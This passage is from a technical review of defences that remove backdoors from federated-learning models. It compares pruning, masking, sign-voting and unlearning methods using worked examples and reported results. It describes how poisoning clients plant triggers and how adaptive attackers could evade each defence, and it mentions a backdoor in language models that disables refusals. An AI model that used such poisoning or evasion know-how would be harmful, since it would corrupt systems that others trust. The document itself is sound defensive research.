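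Suppose a layer has 50 neurons, position 1 is the least active, and the benign clients all put a backdoor neuron at position 30. If one of ten clients is an attacker and puts it at position 50, the average rises only to 32. Four attackers raise it to 38, which may keep the neuron from being pruned if the server stops after pruning 35. Voting limits the attackers' influence. At a pruning rate of 60%, the six benign clients still outvote the four attackers.

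Wu and colleagues tested falsified rankings with 10% of clients malicious and found almost no effect. In a separate test on MNIST with ten clients, pruning stopped finding the backdoor neurons as the number of attackers grew, but the complete procedure still removed most of the backdoor, even when attackers were the majority. The server adjusts the weights itself, so the clients' reports can't distort that step.

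So they have an answer to false reports, though much of it comes from the second step. False reports also matter less once a detector has identified the attackers, as FedUP requires, because the server can ignore those clients' reports. They remain a problem when the detector misses attackers, or when the server has no validation set and must also rely on clients to decide when to stop pruning.

An attacker could also report honestly and design the backdoor to survive the defense. Wu and colleagues considered backdoors that use the same neurons as the normal task and backdoors that avoid extreme weights. They argue that the weight adjustment limits the first kind and pruning limits the second. They don't report testing a backdoor that does both.

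### Flipping updates instead of deleting neurons

*FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025) uses no client reports, because the server measures activations itself on a small set of clean, labelled examples. In the main experiments, this set contained 60 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for three simpler datasets.

FLAIN works on the first dense layer after the convolutional layers. The server must have saved that layer's weights, $w_0$, before training began. When training ends with weights $w$, it finds the inputs to the layer whose average activation on clean data is no higher than a threshold $\lambda$. It replaces the weights attached to those inputs with

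$$w^* = w_0 - (w - w_0)$$

This reverses training's effect on those weights. The server starts with $\lambda$ just above the lowest average activation and raises it in small steps, flipping more weights each time. It stops when accuracy on the clean examples has fallen by a set amount, which was at most 3.5 points in the experiments. It then rescales the layer so that its weights have the same overall size as before.

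Wu and colleagues had found that neurons marked for removal often serve benign inference too, so Ding and colleagues chose flipping to counter the harmful effect of these neurons without losing their normal function. But flipping isn't obviously gentler than pruning. Suppose a weight started at 0.02 and ended at 0.32, and its input averages 0.01 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones. Pruning sets the weight to 0, which changes the signal it passes on by 0.0032 for clean images and 1.6 for triggered ones. Flipping sets it to −0.28, which changes the signal by 0.006 and 3.0, nearly twice as much in both cases.

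Flipping this weight may work better than pruning it because the flipped weight responds to the trigger with a strong signal in the opposite direction, which could cancel some of the backdoor signal that passes through busier neurons. Pruning only removes this weight's contribution and leaves the rest of the backdoor intact. Ding and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for why FLAIN succeeds where pruning the same layer fails.

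The experiments compared pruning with FLAIN on CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients out of ten. With IID data, pruning left attack success rates of 84.1%, 14.5% and 65.3% for three different target labels. FLAIN reduced all three to 0.3% or less and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.6 points. With non-IID data and a trigger split among the attackers, pruning left attack success rates between 79% and 92%, while FLAIN left less than 2% and lowered accuracy by less than five points. In a test with 20 clients, FLAIN kept attack success near zero even when half of them were malicious.

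On MNIST, plain pruning did almost as well as FLAIN, with attack success at 0.2% or lower in all six of these comparisons. That is much better than Wu and colleagues did on the same digits. One likely reason is that Ding and colleagues pruned individual inputs to a dense layer, which are much smaller than whole filters. Their server also had its own clean data.

False reports are thus no objection to FLAIN, but it needs data that the server may not have. Romandini and colleagues criticise other removal methods for the same requirement. Twenty images per class were enough in Ding and colleagues' tests, but those images came from the dataset's own validation set. Images that a server had to collect itself might match the clients' data less closely. Ding and colleagues also did not test attackers who knew about FLAIN and trained the trigger into inputs that clean images keep active.

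### Newer tests of the hypothesis

Recent results are less favourable to dormant-neuron pruning. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) tested Fine-Pruning on federated models trained by 100 clients with non-IID data, where 20% to 40% of the clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, pruning reduced average attack success from 98.4% to 8.7%, but benign accuracy fell from 81.7% to 72.7%. On photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, attack success fell from 99.1% to 9.8%, but accuracy fell from 96.2% to 42.4%, which would make the model too inaccurate to use.

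Wehbi and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on "neuron entanglement", in which the neurons sensitive to the trigger also encode features of clean images. They were promoting a rival method, so the way they set up the comparison may partly explain why the loss was so large even after fine-tuning meant to restore accuracy. But the direction of the result agrees with what Wu and colleagues saw on digits.

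The pattern also appears outside federated learning. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) applied Fine-Pruning to a model that generates molecules. Pruning the least active 10% of neurons left attack success at 95%. Pruning 30% still left attack success at 54%, and the share of valid molecules the model produced without the trigger fell from 97% to 86%.

Low activation on clean data is only indirect evidence that a neuron serves the backdoor. A better measure would be how much the neuron's activation changes when the trigger appears, but defenders seldom have triggered examples. Later methods look instead for neurons that are sensitive to adversarial noise or have large weights. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), newer methods that use only clean data still find only a limited share of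 the neurons that respond most to the trigger.

A backdoor's location in the network may also depend on what it does. *ToxScreen* (2026) pruned poisoned language models by weight size, at random, or by removing whole components. When whole components were removed, a backdoor that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests faded before the model's general ability did. A backdoor that steered the sentiment of a model's answers persisted, and sometimes grew stronger, as the model deteriorated. These tests didn't use activations to choose what to prune, but they are evidence against the assumption that every backdoor occupies a small, separable part of a network.

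Wu et al. and Ding et al. both worked with small images and modest networks, as is typical of the field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček et al. (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 73% evaluated only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that only 58% considered attackers who adapt to the defence. They then tested 15 defences, though not Fine-Pruning, and many that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet.

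If spare neurons do make attacks easier, a server could also put them to use in advance. *TrojanDam* (2025) describes a federated defence that trains redundant neurons by adding images unlike the normal data. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this more than halved the number of neurons with near-zero gradients.

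## Keeping poison separate while the model trains

Pruning a finished model works poorly when the backdoor and the normal task rely on the same neurons. *Lockdown* (Huang, Hu et al., 2023) argues that federated averaging makes such sharing likely because every client trains every weight, and that by the end of training it is hard, if not impossible, to tell which weights are poisoned. It therefore restricts which weights each client can change from the first round, before anyone knows who is malicious.

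### One pruning method, two backdoored models

To test whether federated training makes backdoors harder to prune, the researchers applied the same pruning method, CLP, to two image classifiers with the same design (ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10) and the same kind of backdoor. One was trained centrally on pooled data and the other with FedAvg. CLP, which needs no data, estimates how strongly each output channel of a convolutional layer (one per filter) can react to a small change in its input. It then removes the most sensitive channels, on the theory that a small trigger can't have a large effect without them.

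CLP did much worse on the federated model, where cutting attack success to about 30% lowered benign accuracy by about 35 percentage points. The sensitivities of that model's channels all fell within a narrow range, as did the overall sizes of the channels' weights in the last convolutional layer, so the poisoned channels didn't stand out on either measure. Huang and colleagues call this the "poison-coupling effect".

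This comparison covers only one network, one attack and one pruning method, and it doesn't establish why the federated channels look so alike. Averaging is a plausible cause. If four of 40 clients change a weight by a large amount and the rest leave it alone, the averaged weight changes by only a tenth of that amount. But Wu and colleagues removed many federated backdoors by cutting off extreme weights, which shouldn't work if poisoned weights never stand out. The malicious client in their digit experiments enlarged its updates, which may have produced the extreme weights. A channel can also look ordinary overall while one of its weights is extreme.

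The result also says little about FedUP, which doesn't look for unusual values in the finished model.

### A mask for each client

Lockdown gives every client a mask, a string of ones and zeros that marks which weights the client may train. In the main experiments each mask covered a quarter of the network, about 1.6 million of 6.6 million weights. All clients start with the same random mask, which includes a smaller share of the large layers than of the small ones. A round then goes as follows:

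1. The server sends each client the current values of the weights in its mask. The client treats all other weights as zero.
2. From the second round on, the client first regrows its mask. It calculates, on its own data, the gradient of the error for the weights outside the mask, and adds the weights with the largest gradients.
3. The client trains, changing only the weights in its mask.
4. It prunes the mask by dropping the weights that are now closest to zero in each layer. It will regrow the same number at the start of the next round.
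5. It returns its trained weights and its new mask. For each weight, the server adds up the changes from the clients that trained it and divides by the total number of clients.

If $m_i$ is client $i$'s mask, $f_i$ the error on its data and $\eta$ the size of a training step, each step in stage 3 is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m_i \odot \nabla f_i(w)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying weight by weight, so a zero in the mask cancels the change.

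After the last round, the server counts how many clients have each weight in their masks. It keeps weight $j$ if

$$\sum_i m_{i,j} \ge \theta$$

and sets it to zero otherwise. The threshold $\theta$ was 20 of 40 clients. Huang and colleagues expect attackers to regrow weights that help to recognise the trigger, which benign clients have no reason to choose. The vote then removes those weights, and the server deploys the model without any recovery rounds.

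### A small vote

Suppose ten clients, three of them malicious, have finished training, and a weight needs five votes to survive.

| Weight | Useful for | Benign votes | Malicious votes | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edges and colours in most images | 7 | 3 | 10 | Kept |
| B | The trigger; attackers added it to their masks | 0 | 3 | 3 | Zeroed |
| C | A class that only two benign clients hold | 2 | 0 | 2 | Zeroed |
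| D | The trigger and a common class | 6 | 3 | 9 | Kept |
| E | The trigger; it was in everyone's starting mask | 7 | 3 | 10 | Kept |

FedUP misses weights like B once they stop changing. The vote doesn't depend on whether a weight is still changing, so it removes B no matter how long ago the attackers trained it.

Weight C shows how the vote can hurt benign clients with unusual data, and weight D shows that poison can survive in weights that both groups need.

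Weight E is a less obvious problem. Clients choose which weights to drop by size alone. If the attackers have made E large, a benign client receives the large value from the server and keeps it, because it has no data that would change it. The vote can therefore separate the groups only where their masks have diverged, and attackers who hide the backdoor in the shared starting mask should escape it.

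Huang and colleagues tested roughly this attack, using malicious clients that kept their starting masks, and the default version of Lockdown failed. Swapping many more weights per round restored the protection because benign clients then moved away from the starting mask. The researchers found no remedy for attackers who knew which weights would survive the final vote, but such attackers would need information from the server or from the other clients' masks, which is hard to get.

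### What Lockdown achieved in its own tests

In the main experiment, 40 clients, four of them malicious, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds. The malicious clients added a plus sign to half of their images and labelled those images as horses.

| Data | Method | Attack success | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | FedAvg | 66.1% | 91.0% |
| IID | Lockdown | 7.1% | 90.1% |
| Non-IID | FedAvg | 86.4% | 88.8% |
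| Non-IID | Lockdown | 3.4% | 86.1% |

Lockdown lost 0.9 points of benign accuracy on IID data and 2.7 on non-IID data. The losses were similar in runs without attackers, at 1.0 and 3.4 points, so the masks and the vote cause them rather than the poison. When the researchers made the clients' data more uneven, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss in attacked runs grew to 3.7 points. We would expect this from the example of weight C, since clients with different data agree on fewer weights.

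Lockdown was better at removing attacks that poisoned more images. On non-IID data, attack success under Lockdown was 7.6% when attackers poisoned 5% of their images and 3.3% when they poisoned 80%. Huang and colleagues explain that heavier poisoning makes the attackers' masks differ more from everyone else's. However, poisoning only 5% of images also limited the attack itself, which had a success rate of only 17.3% under plain FedAvg.

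The most informative ablation stopped clients from changing their masks. All 40 masks stayed identical, so the final vote couldn't distinguish between clients. Attack success was 49.4% on IID data and 85.3% on non-IID data, so training a smaller network does little by itself to remove the backdoor.

Surprisingly little swapping was enough. At the default setting, a client replaces at most 0.01% of a layer's weights in a round, and this rate gradually falls to zero. Over 200 rounds, the swaps add up to about 1% of the network, or 4% of a mask. Even at a rate ten times lower, attack success stayed at 5.2% and 8.5%. Attackers who follow the protocol therefore seem to come to rely on the few weights they added themselves, although they could also have poisoned the shared ones.

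Pictures of the weights are consistent with this. In one trained model, a filter in the last convolutional layer was strong in an attacker's mask but missing from a benign client's mask and from the final model. The filter contributed more to the "horse" output than to any other. This example comes from inspecting a single model, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

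Mask size mattered more than the amount of swapping. When each mask covered 80% of the weights instead of 25%, attack success on IID data rose to 61.1%. At 50% coverage, it was 10.9%.

Lockdown's clients and server exchange about a quarter as much data, which is a practical advantage over most defences. But the clients must train with masks from the start, so a server that discovers an attack in an ordinary FedAvg model can't use Lockdown, because it has no masks to count.

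### Reversing the steps that clients disagree on

A server can also keep poison out without restricting what clients train. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, changed only how the server applies the average update. For each weight, the server adds up the signs of the clients' updates, counting +1 for every client that raises the weight and −1 for every client that lowers it. If the sum is large in either direction, the server applies the average as usual. If not, it takes a step of the same size in the opposite direction:

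$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta_{k,j}$ is client $k$'s update to weight $j$, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which multiplies the average update. $\theta$ is again a threshold, but now on a sum of signs rather than a count of clients.

In round 2 of the ten-client example, a weight stood at 0.450. Seven benign clients sent +0.075 and three malicious clients sent −0.425. The signs add up to 7 − 3 = 4, and the average update is −0.075. With a threshold of 5, the server reverses the step and the weight rises to 0.525, closer to the benign clients' target of 0.60. With a threshold of 4, the step stands and the weight falls to 0.375. It falls even though most clients sent positive updates, because the malicious updates are much larger.

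The threshold therefore has to be set high enough, which requires some idea of how many attackers there are. But a high threshold also makes the server reverse useful steps. Suppose 40 clients each have a 55% chance of pushing a weight in the right direction, because the benefit is small compared with the noise in their data. With a threshold of 8, which Ozdayi and colleagues used for 40 clients on CIFAR-10, the server would reverse the step nearly two thirds of the time. They found that their method slowed training.

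In the paper's tests, the drop in attack success seemed worth the lost accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST with IID data, attack success fell from 100% to 0% and benign accuracy from 93.4% to 92.9%. On handwritten digits from 3,383 users, each with a different mix, attack success fell from 99.5% to 0% and accuracy from 98.5% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% for an unattacked model. The loss of accuracy grew with the number of attackers. When 40% of clients were malicious on Fashion-MNIST, the method still removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 92.7% to 82.5%.

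Unlike FedUP, Robust Learning Rate doesn't need a list of attackers. It needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs, so the server could in principle run it under secure aggregation. But clients would have to send the signs of their updates separately, and the server would need a way to stop attackers from reporting false ones.

### Cleaning a model that already has a backdoor

Unlike Lockdown, Robust Learning Rate can start late. On Fashion-MNIST, Ozdayi and colleagues trained normally until benign accuracy passed 93%, which took 41 rounds. Attack success had reached 100% by then. After they switched the method on, attack success fell to 0% by round 124, with accuracy at 93.1%. It wasn't obvious that a late start would work, because once a weight has settled, its average update is zero and reversing it changes nothing.

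Models trained on non-IID data were harder to clean. With a threshold of 7, which had worked when the method ran from the start, attack success on the digits fell from 99% to 2% and then climbed back to 45% by round 500. With a threshold of 8, attack success ended at 1.4%, but accuracy, which had passed 97% before the switch, ended at 93.4%. The attackers took part throughout, so these runs were a harder test than cleaning a model after banning them. Both runs were slower than FedUP is meant to be.

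### Which weights serve the backdoor

Ozdayi and colleagues also tried to measure whether honest and malicious clients influence different weights. After each round, they took images with the trigger and found the 100 weights that mattered most for predicting the attacker's label and the 100 that mattered most for predicting the true label. They ranked the weights by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to a small change in each weight. They then checked whether the server had moved those weights in the direction that favoured the corresponding label or against it.

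They used this to calculate a running score of how much more influence honest clients had on the model than attackers. The score soon turned negative under FedAvg as the model learned the backdoor. It stayed positive under Robust Learning Rate, and the model's error on the attacker's labels rose.

The experiment only loosely supports the paper's explanation of why the method works. The paper itself describes the net influence as "loosely correlated" with how well the model learned the backdoor. The score also leaves out weights that appear on both sides, so it can't show how much the two behaviours overlap, which matters most for pruning. The 100 weights are also a tiny part of a network with about 1.2 million. A few weights clearly can favour one answer over the other, but the experiment doesn't show that the rest of the backdoor is equally separate.

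### How both methods did in later tests

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, retested both methods against AlignIns, their own filter for suspicious updates. The table shows the results for a fixed trigger, with 20% of clients malicious and half of their data poisoned. The 20-client results on non-IID data come from the paper's supplementary material.

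| Dataset and clients | Data | Lockdown: attack success | Lockdown: benign accuracy | Robust Learning Rate: attack success | Robust Learning Rate: benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 clients | IID | 10.8% | 88.6% | 2.0% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 clients | Non-IID | 8.0% | 84.1% | 0.9% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 clients | IID | 24.1% | 62.9% | 99.9% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 clients | Non-IID | 40.1% | 60.9% | 98.9% | 35.8% |
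| CIFAR-10, 100 clients | IID | over 99.9% | 83.5% | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients | Non-IID | 99.9% | 73.9% | 14.1% | 41.6% |

The accuracies in the 20-client rows come from runs without attackers. FedAvg scored 89.5% and 85.1% on CIFAR-10 in those runs. Lockdown scored about one point lower, and Robust Learning Rate scored between 10 and 25 points lower.

The Lockdown results roughly match the original ones on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, but not on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Huang and colleagues had reported attack success of 1.9% and 2.5% on CIFAR-100, with a different network and half the share of attackers. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, they had reported about 3%, while Xu and colleagues measured 72.1%. When 30% of clients were malicious, the same share as in Romandini and colleagues' label-flipping experiments, Lockdown also lost much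 of its protection against two more sophisticated attacks.

The 100-client result is the most damaging for Lockdown. The server drew 20 clients at random each round, as real federated systems often do, whereas Lockdown's published algorithm uses every client in every round. Xu and colleagues don't explain the collapse. Sampling gave each client about a fifth as many chances to change its mask, but this alone shouldn't disable the vote, since a tenth of the usual swapping was enough in the original tests. The threshold or the implementation may also have played a part. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune Lockdown for the new setting. Still, anyone planning to use Lockdown with sampled clients would need to test it first.

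Robust Learning Rate mostly fails in the opposite way, by removing backdoors but making the model less accurate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the method reversing steps on which benign clients happen to disagree. They also object that it counts signs on every weight, including the many that hardly matter. Huang and colleagues had already found that, on non-IID CIFAR-10, benign accuracy fell from 88.8% to 72.9% with the method, while attack success was still 29.5%.

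Dao and colleagues tested the defence with 10% of clients malicious. On handwritten characters, attack success with a fixed trigger was 0.2%, but in a run without attackers benign accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for FedAvg. A low attack success rate means little when the model gets most clean images wrong. On CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack, down from 58.2% under FedAvg. This average makes the defence look steadier than it was. Attack success reached 100% at some point in the run and was above 50% in 97 rounds after the attackers had stopped. Against triggers that attackers had optimised, attack success was still above 60%.

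The original tests of both methods also included an attack in which each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger. Lockdown held attack success to 2.5% or less, but both it and Ozdayi and colleagues' method were tested with the complete trigger. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) trained models on split triggers and found that the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole. A defence could therefore block the complete trigger but leave some of its pieces working.

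## Undoing the poison without locating it

FedUP scores weights, dormant-neuron pruning ranks neurons and Lockdown counts votes, all to find the poison. There is a case for skipping this search. A recovered model has to behave like the retrained baseline, but it doesn't need the same weights. Where the attack and the normal task share weights, there may be no separate set of poisoned weights to find. The benign clients have to retrain the model after pruning anyway, so the server could instead move the whole model away from its poisoned state and let their retraining determine the new weights.

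The reasoning behind FedUP is similar, since Romandini and colleagues also expect a disturbance to speed up natural forgetting. The two approaches differ on whether the disturbance needs to target particular weights.

### Replaying the training history

The earliest methods rebuilt the model from records. FedEraser, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, introduced, has the server save every client's update at regular intervals, by default every second round. To remove a client, the server goes back to the untrained model and works through the saved rounds. In each one, the remaining clients train for about half the usual time, starting from the rebuilt model. The server keeps the length of a client's old update, $U$, but takes the direction from the new one, $\hat U$:

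$$\tilde U = \|U\|\,\frac{\hat U}{\|\hat U\|}$$

FedEraser should be four times as fast as retraining because it runs half as many rounds and each takes half the training time. On CIFAR-10 it took 751 seconds instead of 3,010, and accuracy was about half a point lower. When Liu and colleagues added up the old updates without correcting their direction, accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 56.2% for FedEraser.

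*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) has the server estimate most of the new updates itself. The server saves every global model and every client's update, then corrects each old update for the difference between the old model and the rebuilt one. In the ten-client example, replaying the benign updates gave 0.675 instead of 0.60 because the benign clients had sent +0.075 while the weight was at 0.45. Each benign update shrinks by 0.5 for every unit the weight rises, so if the rebuilt weight is already at 0.60, the corrected update is 0.075 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0 and the weight stays at 0.60.

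In a real network, the 0.5 becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, and the server has to approximate this matrix. To stop errors building up, the server requests real updates from the clients in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In one backdoor experiment with 40 malicious clients, FedRecover cut attack success from 100% to 1%, the same as retraining, with 88% less work for the clients than retraining.

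These savings don't always appear in other researchers' tests. On handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues measured 406 seconds for retraining, 490 for FedEraser and 744 for FedRecover. FedRecover moves much of the work to the server rather than eliminating it. If an attacker took part from the first round, the server also has no clean later model to start from and has to replay everything.

FedRecover's records take up a lot of space. A ResNet-18, which is small by current standards, has about 11 million weights, or 45 megabytes at four bytes each. With 20 clients and 200 rounds, FedRecover would have to store about 180 gigabytes of updates.

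Keeping client updates also weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. Jiang (2024), in *Efficient Federated Unlearning with Adaptive Differential Privacy Preservation*, warns that anyone who obtains the stored updates may be able to reconstruct clients' data from them. The server must also record which client sent each update, but Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Unlearning Made Practical*, point out that federated updates are supposed to be short-lived.

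### Negating a layer

NoT keeps no records. Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues (2025), in *NoT*, multiply the weights in one layer, usually the first, by −1 and leave the rest alone:

$$\theta'_1 = -\theta_1, \qquad \theta'_\ell = \theta_\ell \ \text{ for every other layer } \ell$$

The remaining clients then train the model as usual.

Negating the first-layer filters is so disruptive because the next layer has learned to work with their original outputs and can't do much with the new ones. Khalil and colleagues describe this as breaking the co-adaptation between layers. Suppose two filters output 2 and −1 for some image. Many networks replace negative outputs with zero, so the next layer receives 2 and 0. After negation, the filters output −2 and 1, and the next layer receives 0 and 1.

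They want the error to rise because a converged model changes slowly. They prove a lower bound on the training time $t$ that forgetting takes. Leaving out the averages over random training noise, it is

$$t \ge \frac{(\text{change in loss gap})^2}{L^2\,\big(\text{change in retained loss} + A\big)}$$

The retained loss is the model's error on the data to keep, and the loss gap is the difference between its error on the data to forget and the retained loss. $L$ limits how fast the gap can change as the weights move, and $A$ accounts for noise in training. At convergence the retained loss can hardly fall any further, so the denominator is small and forgetting takes a long time. Negation raises the retained loss, giving it more room to fall. This reduces the lower bound on forgetting time, which makes fast forgetting possible but doesn't guarantee it.

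Randomising the network would also raise the error, but it would destroy everything the clients had learned. A negated filter still responds to the same edges and colours, with the sign reversed, so recovery should be faster than starting again. The proof that negation preserves each layer's usefulness doesn't cover ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative outputs with zero, but Khalil and colleagues conjecture that the result holds approximately for networks that use it.

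After recovery, the layers of a NoT model responded to inputs much like those of a retrained model and less like those of the original. This suggests that the benign clients did not restore the old model, poison included, by simply flipping the signs of the first layer's weights back.

The choice of disturbance also mattered, even though it wasn't aimed at the poison. Giving the same layer of an image model random new weights, or adding noise to it, had about the same result as continuing to train without any disturbance. Negation worked much better.

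In the main tests, one of ten clients asked the server to forget its clean data. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, a retrained model classified 48.3% of that client's images correctly. Ordinary further training left the figure at 94.2%, while NoT lowered it to 50.8% with less than half the communication of retraining. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the figure was 72.0% after NoT and 60.0% after retraining, so forgetting was incomplete.

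The backdoor test is less informative. One client put a trigger on 80% of its images, and after NoT the model agreed with that client's labels 15.6% of the time, compared with 15.7% after retraining. But agreement was only 23.2% after further training alone, so negation had little left to remove. Khalil and colleagues didn't report the attack success rate.

Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026) compared NoT with their own method in *f-fum*. On CIFAR-100 with five clients, one of them malicious, NoT reduced attack success from 72.1% to 0.6%, and benign accuracy fell from 47.9% to 44.4%. On Fashion-MNIST with ten clients, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 46.8%. They caution that low attack success can reflect damage to the model rather than forgetting. They gave every method the same number of communication rounds, so NoT's accuracy might have recovered further with more rounds.

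Mora and colleagues object that the negated model is the same whichever client leaves. Removing an attacker differs from removing any other client only in who takes part in the recovery rounds.

### Subtracting what the attackers sent

A server that knows who the attackers are can use their updates to decide which way to move the model. In PUF, Mora and colleagues' method, a departing client trains for one last round, and the server reverses the sign of its update before averaging. In the ten-client example, the weight has settled at 0.30 because the seven benign clients' contribution of 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 cancels the three attackers' contribution of −0.105. Reversing the attackers' contribution moves the weight to 0.51 in a single round, most of the way to 0.60. The server can also scale the reversed update up or down.

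PUF is designed for clients who want to be forgotten. An attacker who knew the server would reverse its update could send an honest one, and the server would then subtract useful knowledge from the model. The server could instead reverse the update that exposed the attacker, which it already has, but one round is a small sample of what the attacker did.

FAUN, from Zhao and colleagues, uses the attackers' last ten updates. Recovery goes as follows:

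1. The server averages each attacker's last ten updates, to smooth out differences between rounds. For attacker $i$ the average is $\bar g^i$.
2. It amplifies the average by adding a small change, $\delta^i$, which it chooses to cause as much error as possible on a small set of clean data. A limit $\epsilon$ on its overall size keeps it small.
3. It averages the results over all the attackers to get one elimination update, $\bar g^*$.
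4. It collects a normal round of updates from the benign clients, applies them, and subtracts the elimination update as well.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds, then stops subtracting and lets the benign clients continue training.

The search in step 2 and the subtraction in step 4 are

$$\delta^i = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(w - \bar g^i - \delta), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\mathcal{A} - \bar g^*$$

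where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the clean data, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\mathcal{A}$ the benign clients' combined gradient.

The signs in FAUN's formulas don't quite work as printed. Elsewhere in the paper an update is a gradient, and the server subtracts gradients to move the model in the direction the clients want, so subtracting the attackers' gradients again would add more poison. If the stored updates are changes to the weights instead, subtracting them does undo the attackers' work. But the server would then also be subtracting a $\delta^i$ that it chose to do as much damage as possible when subtracted. In that case FAUN works partly like NoT, by damaging the model and having the benign clients repair it. The results would be hard to explain if the server had been adding poison, so the code probably differs from the formulas or uses changes to the weights.

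Zhao and colleagues tested FAUN with 20 clients, six of them malicious. Each attacker put triggers on 10% of its data.

| Dataset | Attack success: poisoned | Attack success: FAUN | Attack success: retrained | Benign accuracy: poisoned | Benign accuracy: FAUN | Benign accuracy: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
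| News texts | 44.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 88.6% | 90.2% | 90.3% |

FAUN performed nearly as well as retraining on all three datasets. It used 50 rounds instead of 200, and on the digits dataset it took 124 seconds instead of 406. Two rounds of subtraction brought attack success below 10%, and eight brought it below 1%. FAUN also repaired the damage from an attack meant to ruin the model altogether, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining.

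These tests didn't compare subtraction with continuing to train with the benign clients, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from subtraction. Subtraction probably accounts for much of the improvement on CIFAR-10, where Dao and colleagues found that fixed-trigger backdoors lasted 263 rounds after the attackers stopped.

FAUN stores much less than FedRecover, but the server still has to keep the last ten updates from every client, because any of them could turn out to be malicious. For 20 clients and a ResNet-18, that is about nine gigabytes. The server also has to collect the clean data itself, and the paper doesn't give the size of the set it used.

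### Zeroing and subtracting compared

Suppose a model has two weights, and three of the ten clients are malicious. Weight A, from the earlier example, has settled at 0.30. Weight B matters only for images with the trigger. The attackers have raised it from 0.10 to 0.50, and each still sends an update of +0.04 every round.

The server can run FedUP and set one weight to zero. Alternatively, it can subtract the attackers' average update for ten rounds while the benign clients train, as in FAUN but without the added change $\delta^i$. In both cases, the benign clients then train for ten more rounds.

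| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value without the attack | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Poisoned value | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Benign update | +0.15 | 0 |
| Malicious update | −0.35 | +0.04 |
| After FedUP zeroes one weight | 0 | 0.50 |
| After FedUP and benign training | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After ten rounds of subtraction | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| After subtraction and benign training | 0.60 | 0.10 |

FedUP zeroes A because benign and malicious clients diverge on it far more than on B. The benign clients then train A back to 0.60, which they would have done anyway, and B stays poisoned. Subtraction changes every weight in proportion to the attackers' updates, so it also corrects B, which would never rank first.

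However, subtraction has no built-in stopping point. It drives A well past 0.60 because an update measures how strongly the attackers are pushing the weight, not how far they have already moved it. The benign clients correct A, but B ends up at exactly 0.10 only because of the particular numbers used here. If B's malicious update had been +0.10, subtraction would have taken B to −0.50 and no client would have brought it back.

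When the attackers were active, averaging reduced their update to B from 0.04 to 0.012, because they were only three clients in ten. The server now subtracts the full 0.04 each round, so ten rounds of subtraction undo about 33 rounds of poisoning at that rate. This may help explain how ten stored updates can remove poison that built up over 200 rounds.

If the attackers had finished training B before the server caught them, their updates to it would be zero and subtraction would leave it at 0.50. FAUN, like FedUP, therefore depends on the attackers still misbehaving, although it uses updates from the last ten rounds instead of one. NoT doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the attackers' updates. Zeroing B would also work well no matter when the attackers had trained it, since zero is close to 0.10, but the server would have to find B first.

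### Protecting what the clients share

Malicious clients also train on clean data, so subtracting their updates removes some useful knowledge. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) try to limit this loss in *FedCARE*, which builds on gradient ascent. In gradient ascent, the departing client changes the weights to raise the error on its own data. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Federated Unlearning*, reduced the damage this can do by limiting how far the weights could move from a reference model built from the other clients' models.

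FedCARE limits the direction of each step instead. The server first trains a generator, a small network that produces artificial images of each class. This requires no real images, because the server adjusts the generator until the global model recognises its output. The server then sends the generator to the departing client, which calculates two gradients. The gradient $g_{\text{tar}}$ points in the direction that raises the error on the client's own data fastest, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ does the same for the artificial images, which stand in for knowledge that all the clients share.

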